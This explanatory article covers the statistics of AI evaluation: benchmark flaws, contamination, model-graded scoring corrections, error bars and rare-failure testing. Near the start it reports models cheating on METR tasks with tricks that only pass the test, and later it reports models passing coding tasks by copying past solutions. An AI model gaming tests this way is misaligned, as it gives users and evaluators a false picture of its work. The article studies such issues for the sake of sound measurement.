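|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
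| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The first interval accounts for random variation in the tasks and runs, but not for a different scoring rule, and the other two estimates fall outside it.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring how much real work the model can do, since a programmer who asked for working code would have no use for a trick that only passes the test. The second estimate, which leaves out the cheating attempts, describes a different set of tasks, because the exclusion left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure also depends on detecting it, because undetected cheating counts as success.

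### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

Programming ought to be easier to score than conversation, since a computer can run the code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, does this with 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and writes a change. Hidden tests then run on the new code, and the model passes only if every test succeeds.

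Before OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers checking each one, and removed those they found faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

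The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required implementation details missing from the problem description. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

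OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had trouble with them. Such problems are more likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But about 82 of the 138 were flawed, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and the audit can't show how much of the remaining 19.1% came from model errors rather than flawed problems.

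OpenAI also found that some models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem's description and the original programmer's solution when given only the problem's identification number. This violates the third of the five conditions, that developers settle on a model without seeing the test inputs. A model that has memorized the original solution will also use the function name that a faulty test requires.

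OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate check of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

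Some of the broken tasks instead have tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

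A larger test of the same kind would not remove scoring errors, just as it would not remove wrong labels in image datasets. The share of wrongly scored cases could be several times higher for SWE-Bench Pro than for those datasets, even though experts wrote the code and a computer ran the tests.

### Grading by another model

Open-ended answers often can't be checked by running tests, and human graders are expensive, so developers commonly have a second language model grade the first one's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists known faults of these graders, such as verdicts that can change with the wording of the instructions or the order in which two answers appear. Most testers still treat the grades as the truth or apply rough fixes. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) write in *JudgeBench* that people rarely check how reliable these graders are. On their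 benchmark, which measures this reliability, the graders ranged from near chance to about 80% accuracy, according to Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

An unreliable grader can still be useful if its error rates are known. Some of the answers that it passes are right and some are wrong, so

observed pass rate = true rate × true pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false pass rate

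The true rate is the share of answers that are really right. The true pass rate is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and the false pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

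Suppose a machine grader passes 90% of the shop assistant's replies. If it passes 98% of right replies and 40% of wrong ones, the true rate is

(0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 86%

If the grader passes 60% of wrong replies, the true rate is only 79%. In both cases the grader passes almost all right replies, and the observed score is 90%. The true rates differ only because the grader passes a different share of wrong replies, and an overall figure for its accuracy would largely hide this.

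The observed rate can also be too low. With a false pass rate of 40%, this happens when the assistant's true accuracy is above about 95%, because the grader then wrongly rejects more replies than it wrongly passes.

The denominator in the formula measures how well the grader distinguishes correct replies from incorrect ones. If the grader passes both equally often, the denominator is zero and the grades carry no information. Dividing by a small denominator turns a slight error in the estimated pass rates into a large error in the result.

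The shop can estimate these pass rates by having its clerks grade some replies that the machine has also graded. These estimates add uncertainty, mostly about the false pass rate, because wrong replies are scarce. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this added uncertainty. In their simulations with 1,000 machine-graded answers and 200 human-graded ones, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as it should. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few particular accuracies.

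Even after the correction, the automated grades are only as good as the human grades. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree, or that a procedure fixed in advance resolves their disagreements, and they treat the result as the correct grade.

### Combining human and machine grades

If human grades are needed anyway to correct a machine grader, it might be better to use the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven machine graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For all seven, using the human votes directly would have given a more precise estimate than using the same votes to correct the machine grader. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, using a machine grader did improve on the human grades alone.

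Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced prediction-powered inference, which usually makes better use of the same data. The machine grades a large set of replies, and both the machine and the clerks grade a small random sample from the same population. The tester measures how much higher or lower the machine scored the sample than the clerks did, and subtracts that difference from the machine's score on the large set.

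Suppose the machine passes 90% of 10,000 replies. On a further 500 that the clerks also grade, it passes 450 and the clerks accept 431. The machine passed 19 more replies than the clerks accepted, or 3.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 90% − 3.8% = 86.2%. The tester doesn't need to calculate the true and false pass rates. The comparison of methods below supposes that the machine passed 28 of the 69 wrong replies in the sample of 500, about the 40% assumed above, and uses the normal approximation for the lower bounds.

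| Method | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine grades, uncorrected | 90.0% | 0.3 points | 89.5% (not valid) |
| 500 clerk grades alone | 86.2% | 1.5 points | 83.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 86.2% | 1.8 points | 83.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86.2% | 1.2 points | 84.2% |

The uncorrected grades give the most precise result, but it is also the only misleading one, because its lower bound is more than three points above the best estimate of the true accuracy. The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than the clerks' grades alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, provided both sets of replies come from the same population.

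The method remains valid however bad the grader is, because the clerks' sample measures the grader's average error directly. A bad grader only makes the estimate less precise, sometimes less precise than the clerks' grades alone. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much weight the machine's grades get. The estimate is

clerks' rate + λ × (machine's rate on the large set − machine's rate on the small set)

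With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the machine grader. The tester chooses the λ that gives the smallest expected error. This λ is close to zero when the grader can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Machine grading saves only a modest amount of human grading. In the example, the clerks would have to grade about 790 replies to reach the same precision without the machine, so 10,000 machine grades replace fewer than 300 human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, argue that for the most advanced models, a machine grader can't help more than doubling the number of human labels would, and they found smaller savings than that in their experiments.

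Both methods can fail when the shop reuses old human grades, but the subtraction method can fail even if the grader's pass rates for right and wrong replies stay the same. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls from 86% to 70% after a product recall, while the grader still passes 98% of right replies and 40% of wrong ones. It now passes 80.6% of all replies. Subtracting the old difference of 3.8 points gives an estimate of about 77%, well above the true 70%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 70%, because it uses the old grades only to estimate the grader's two pass rates, which don't depend on how common right and wrong replies are. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

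But the rate at which a grader passes wrong answers can also change, especially when a different model writes them. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when Fiedler used Mistral Large as the grader and corrected both models' scores with the same pass rates, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The grader's pass rates for correct and wrong answers were only 9 points apart for Gemma 3 but 38 points apart for Qwen 2.5, so no single correction could work for both models.

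Even with separate human grades for each model, PPI++ overstated Gemma 3's lead, estimating it at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones for each model, and making weaker claims when the grader separates them poorly. The shop's clerks therefore need to grade a fresh sample whenever the supplier updates the assistant's model, even if the grader stays the same.

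### Whether the score measures what its name suggests

A tester can apply a scoring rule perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists say a score has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tests of AI systems. It separates a broad concept, such as safety, from a precise definition of it, and the definition from the procedure that a tester carries out. The procedure can fail to match the definition, as when a machine grader passes wrong answers, and human grades can reveal and correct that kind of error. No statistical correction helps when the definition fails to match the concept.

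One example of a bad definition calls a response undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two graders would agree on every response, and a random sample would give a valid bound on how often the word appears, but that bound would have nothing to do with safety. The binomial formula works with any rule that settles every case, so agreement between graders is no evidence that they are measuring something useful.

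Real cases are less obvious. Chouldechova and colleagues compare them to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Even if the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the result doesn't establish that the new treatment is better overall, because that may also depend on side effects and cost. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which many people read as a measure of software engineering skill, have the same weakness. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark the models had seen in training.

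The shop has to choose what "correct" means. A reply could count as correct if it agrees with the written returns policy, or if it solves the customer's problem without another message. An assistant that quotes the policy accurately to everyone could do well by the first definition and badly by the second. The second is closer to what the managers want, but it would also count a customer who gave up and went elsewhere as a success. If the clerks used the first definition, the 84.2% in the table supports the claim that at least 84% of replies to messages like those in the sample agree with the returns policy. The managers would need a separate test to find out how many customers got their problem solved.

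## What error bars on language model benchmarks measure

The shop's managers could save their clerks some work by looking up a model's scores on published benchmarks. Most of these scores have no error bars, but some do, such as 80% plus or minus 2 points, and these look similar to the sorting office's guarantee. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from research papers. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

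AI companies often omit error bars too. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that system cards, which companies publish with new models, generally still lacked them. It quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who says the company calculates error bars internally. He blames their absence from published results on "a mix of bad historical convention and laziness" and on trying to write for a worldwide audience.

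### The imagined pool of questions

An interval around a benchmark score usually rests on the assumption that the questions are a random sample from a larger pool. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, Miller (2024) supposes that this pool is "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" and calls it a super-population. The interval then estimates the model's average score over the whole pool, and Miller treats that average as a measure of the model's underlying skill.

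Miller's pool has no sampling frame, so nobody can draw a second sample from it as the sorting office can from its mail. People write benchmark questions or pick them from exams, websites and older datasets, and the pool is whatever else those people might have written or picked. *Measuring what Matters* found that benchmark makers often took tasks from existing sources without making them representative of what the benchmark was meant to measure. In 27% of the benchmarks, they relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever is easy to get.

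Collecting more questions in the same way doesn't correct sampling bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation in which responses that people had rejected were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample. The researchers analyzed the sample as if it were random. The bias remained as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time because they narrowed around the wrong value.

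A tester can also ignore the pool and estimate accuracy on only the questions in the benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls this "benchmark accuracy", and calls accuracy on the wider range of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy has wider intervals, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the questions themselves matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. The shop's managers want to know the accuracy on their own customers' messages, which neither number measures.

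### Variation between questions and between answers

A classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, but a language model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A benchmark score therefore varies both because another set of questions might be easier or harder and because the model might answer the same questions differently.

Suppose each question has its own probability that the model answers it correctly. Let B be the variance of these probabilities between questions, and W the average variance of the score on a single question. If the model answers each of n independent questions K times, then

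standard error = √((B + W/K) / n)

The standard error is the standard deviation of the measured score across repetitions of the test, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding answers per question shrinks only the second, W/K.

In one of Miller's examples, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard errors are as follows.

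| Answers per question | For the larger pool | For these 1,000 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 points | 1.29 points |
| 4 | 1.12 points | 0.65 points |
| 10 | 1.00 points | 0.41 points |
| 100 | 0.92 points | 0.13 points |

A tester can measure the model's score on these particular questions almost exactly by having the model answer them enough times. But the standard error for the larger pool never falls below 0.91 points, because repeated answers don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of the pool's questions.

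The balance between B and W differs from task to task, even at the same average score. NIST tested 22 models, which averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple data tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered each table problem more consistently, but the table problems differed more from one another. Collecting more answers per question would therefore narrow the error bars more for the fallacies, while adding questions would narrow them more for the tables.

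One common mistake is to count every answer as an independent trial. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions are then treated as a sample of 10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 1.0. Another mistake is to report only the variation between repeated runs and let readers assume that it includes the variation from the choice of questions. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, for this. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), OpenAI also resamples only the model's attempts at each problem to compute the intervals in its system cards, but it warns there that they can be too narrow.

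Testers sometimes try to remove the variation between answers by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Miller advises against this. On true/false questions with the same even spread of probabilities, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for a single answer per question does not change, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. The shop would also be testing the model at different settings from those its customers use.

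### Questions that come in groups

The number of questions can overstate how much information a benchmark contains. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. This breaks the fifth condition of the guarantee, that the trials are independent.

The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For n items in groups of m, with a correlation of r between the scores of two items in the same group, it is

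n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Every item counts in full when r is 0, and each group counts as a single item when r is 1. With groups of ten and an r of only 0.1, the denominator is 1.9, so 1,000 questions give as much information as about 526 independent ones.

The shop faces the same problem if its clerks grade whole conversations instead of single messages. At that correlation, a sample of 10,000 messages from 1,000 conversations of ten would give about the same precision as 5,260 independent messages. The one-sided margin around a measured accuracy of 96.6% would grow only from 0.30 to 0.41 percentage points, because the sample is large and the clustering is weak.

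In practice the correlation can be much higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to generate many variants of each school mathematics problem. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the variants and repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. The standard deviation of the score from test to test was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the right value only about half the time.

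The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74, which gives an effective sample size of 13. For coding tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was typically below 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered standard errors correct for this without a separate estimate of r. For every pair of questions in the same group, the tester multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. The tester then sums these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. If the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, most products are positive and the standard error grows. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error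 for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but increased it by only 10% for RACE-H, another reading test.

The correction needs many groups, because it uses the groups in the test to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu tried a closely related method, which resamples whole groups, on tests of 40 coding tasks. Its 95% intervals contained the right value 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one. Using a correlation from other models' earlier results to widen the ordinary interval raised the figure to 94% or 95%.

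### Four harmful prompts out of 328

Repeated answers and grouped questions can also make it unclear what a reported rate refers to. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases where its response was worse than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

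But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The four cases count prompts, while users receive single responses, so Kaur argues that a claim about deployment needs the rate per response. Nobody can calculate that rate from the card because it doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been 4 to 20 of them, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%. The card does report that in one of the four cases the model went wrong in about half of its responses.

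The rate per prompt is useful for someone worried about an attacker who tries the same request five times, and the rate per response is useful for someone counting harmful replies. A reader needs to know which rate the developer reports and how similar responses to the same prompt are.

Developers rarely publish the numbers outsiders need to calculate even a simple bound. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None of the nine disclosures described how the trials depended on each other. Kaur plans a fuller audit, so the count may change.

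### Small benchmarks

Difficult questions are expensive to write and check, so many newer benchmarks are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine learning benchmark with 75. Most published error bars use the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works poorly for small samples.

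Researchers tested the normal approximation on 80,000 simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which a tester computes by repeatedly resampling the benchmark's own results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

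Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. The Bayesian method first treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates those probabilities using the results. After s correct answers to n questions, the updated distribution is a beta distribution, Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval covers its middle 95%. On a benchmark of 20 questions, the 95% intervals compare as follows.

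| Method | 18 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval is the widest because its coverage never falls below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious, which is reasonable for a leaderboard. But their main results average over true accuracies drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, which is what the Bayesian method assumes, so that method was bound to do well. They also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian method's coverage generally didn't fall below the normal approximation's. A guarantee has to hold whatever the true accuracy is, not only on average, so Clopper-Pearson is still the right choice for a guarantee.

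In simulations of small benchmarks with grouped questions, intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level. A Bayesian method reached the stated level, but it used the same model of the groups that had generated the data. A tester with a real benchmark would have to guess that model.

### Questions in the training data

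Error bars don't account for contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the model's training data. Contamination breaks the third condition, that the developers settle on the model without seeing the test inputs. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people publish and discuss benchmark questions, so contamination can happen by accident.

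Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions of some kind, but has memorized the answers to 20% of the benchmark. It will score

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 60% = 68%

With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 71%, well above the true accuracy of 60%. A larger benchmark would not remove this error, just as it would not remove the error from wrong labels, but the size of the error from memorization depends on the model. An outsider usually can't tell how many questions a model has memorized, even when an audit finds some, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did.

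Keeping the questions secret is the most direct remedy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a program that tests models on datasets developers can't see. Researchers contribute the data, and NIST runs the tests. This protects the third condition as long as the questions stay secret. It doesn't provide a known population, because researchers still choose which questions to contribute.

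### Models that change under the same name

The third condition also requires that the model stay the same between the test and its use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can ensure this by keeping a copy. But as Kaur notes of harm rates, a test result applies to the model together with the procedure around it, and the customer of a hosted service controls only part of that. According to Dobriban, the most powerful models run on their providers' machines, and outsiders can only send inputs and observe outputs. The provider can replace the weights, system prompt or safety filters without changing the model's name, and an interval from last month's test then describes a system that is no longer in use. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, misbehavior rates shifted while a single model was in use, which suggests that such changes can matter, although users' requests changed too.

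Even an unchanged hosted model can give different answers at the same settings, because of rounding on the provider's servers. A tester can try to prevent this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Wang calls that approach "brittle", because it works only on exactly the same model. Asking each question several times is better, because it measures the variation. But if the tester sends all the questions within an hour, the result covers only how the service behaved in that hour. Repeating the test on different days would include more of the variation that customers experience.

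### Comparing two models

Error bars are more useful for comparing models than for certifying one. When two models answer the same questions, the tester can subtract one score from the other on each question and calculate the standard error of the differences. This is called a paired comparison. For two models A and B, the variance of the difference on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

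The last term, the covariance, is positive if the models tend to get the same questions wrong. The estimated difference between their scores is then more precise than it would be if the scores were independent. Wang, a researcher at Meta, calculated how much precision this adds on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level |
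|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes much of the variation between questions, and averaging removes the variation between answers, so the two work best together. Across many benchmarks and model pairs, Wang found that variation between answers usually made up most of what remained after pairing. On one coding benchmark, the remaining variation between questions was larger when he lowered the temperature to 0.2.

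A tester can also choose the number of questions needed to detect the smallest difference that matters. Miller calculates that detecting a true gap of 3 points with 80% probability takes about 969 independent questions, if the paired differences have a variance of 1/9 and answers to the same question vary negligibly. With only 198 questions and more typical variation between answers, a test with one answer per question can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. Collecting ten answers per question lowers this minimum to 7.5 points.

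The shop can use a paired comparison to check whether its supplier has changed the model. Suppose the clerks keep 500 old messages and grade the assistant's replies to them every month. This month, 15 replies went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, a net loss of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the paired difference is 0.9 points, so chance alone would rarely produce such a loss. With accuracy around 90%, comparing only the two overall scores would give a standard error of 1.9 points, and the clerks would probably dismiss the drop as noise.

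Contamination can still bias a paired comparison, since one model may have memorized more of the questions than the other. The comparison also does not directly measure which model is better at other kinds of questions. If two suppliers' models score 84% and 80% on a benchmark of customer-service questions, and the paired interval for the difference runs from 2 to 6 points, the managers have good evidence that the first model is better at questions like those, which is a sensible reason to try it first. They still have no lower bound on its accuracy in the shop, where the messages come from different people and the clerks grade the replies by the shop's own rule.

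## Rare failures and deliberate attacks

Some mistakes are so serious that the shop's managers would want them to be far rarer than one reply in a hundred. For example, the assistant might give one customer's address to another. Suppose the managers want to certify that this happens in fewer than one reply in a million. Suppose also that they meet every condition of the guarantee, so they draw messages at random from the real population and the clerks recognize every such reply. By the rule of three, the clerks would still have to check about three million replies and find no case. At one reply a minute, this would take one clerk 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

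The calculation is the same for a postcode reader or an autopilot, and engineers ran into this limit long before large language models existed.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

A common safety requirement for passenger aircraft allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a system with a failure rate of one per billion hours would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

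In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Testing can't show that a system meets this target, because a system that just meets it runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. That is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

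Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A language model can also answer test prompts much faster than customers write them. But Butler and Finelli add that the tester has to determine whether each output is right, which often takes longer than producing it. For the shop, checking the answers is the slowest part of testing.

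Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. For a 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it must first have run a billion without one. A tester who already had good reasons to trust the system can claim more, but most of the support for that claim comes from those reasons. In one of their examples, 1,000 hours of testing supports a median time to failure of a million hours only if the tester already more or less believed that figure.

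Self-driving cars have the same problem at less extreme rates. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

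Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even more driving. If their true death rate were 20% lower, the normal approximation would require about five billion miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the source of these figures, concludes that test driving is not a practical way to get clear evidence, because it would take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles. In Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*, Paddock says that even ten million miles would not be enough for statistical conclusions. After ten million miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate would still be about 27 times the rate of 1.09.

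### Attempts to get by with fewer tests

Programmers usually fix each fault they find, so they might try to predict a program's reliability from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli did this with an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

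A mechanical engineer can test a part under heavier loads than it will carry in use and infer that it is safe under normal ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, because software fails on particular combinations of events rather than at high levels of some identifiable stress.

Another approach is to add a second safeguard. Suppose the assistant reveals an address in one reply in 1,000, and a separate program that checks its replies misses one such reply in 1,000. Together they let through an address in one reply in a million. Each rate can be measured with a few thousand trials, but the checker's trials have to use mistakes that this assistant makes. Testers could more easily invent mistakes, but those may be easier to spot. To collect about 3,000 real ones, the shop would have to generate three million replies.

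Two programs often do not fail independently, so assuming independence is not a safe way to avoid this work. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the others.

Cheaper computing now lets engineers simulate very extensive testing. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that this shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment and the judge of the outputs are trustworthy. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly collect.

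The shop could use a machine grader in this way. If the grader catches 60% of the replies that reveal an address, five million clean replies support the same bound as three million that the clerks have checked. If it also mistakenly flags one good reply in 1,000, the clerks have to look at about 5,000 false alarms, which would take one person only two weeks. But the guarantee then depends on the 60% catch rate, and the shop has almost no real cases from which to estimate it because the failure is so rare.

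### How much a clean test is worth

Kaur, who compared safety benchmarks with real traffic, also calculated how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful outputs. She compares two possibilities, a harm rate of p and a lower rate of, for instance, half of p. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For n independent prompts, it is

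Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

The tester multiplies the odds of the higher rate by Λ, so a Λ of 1 means the test provided no information. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench and a p of 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance after a clean result. With a p of 1 in 100, Λ is 0.073 and the chance falls to 7%.

Kaur also calculates the probability, (1 − p)ⁿ, that a model with harm rate p passes the test without a harmful output. Her main results for the two calculations follow.

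| Assumed harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts that bring this chance below 5% | Prompts for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The required number of prompts grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. If a developer can afford at most N prompts, there is a boundary rate below which even a clean result on all N is too weak. It is approximately

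p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N × (1 − r))

where τ is the likelihood ratio that the developer requires and r is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one. With 100,000 prompts, an r of one half and a requirement that a clean result at least halve the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

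The boundary depends on the developer's budget and on how strong the evidence must be. Kaur derives the required strength from how bad each wrong decision would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

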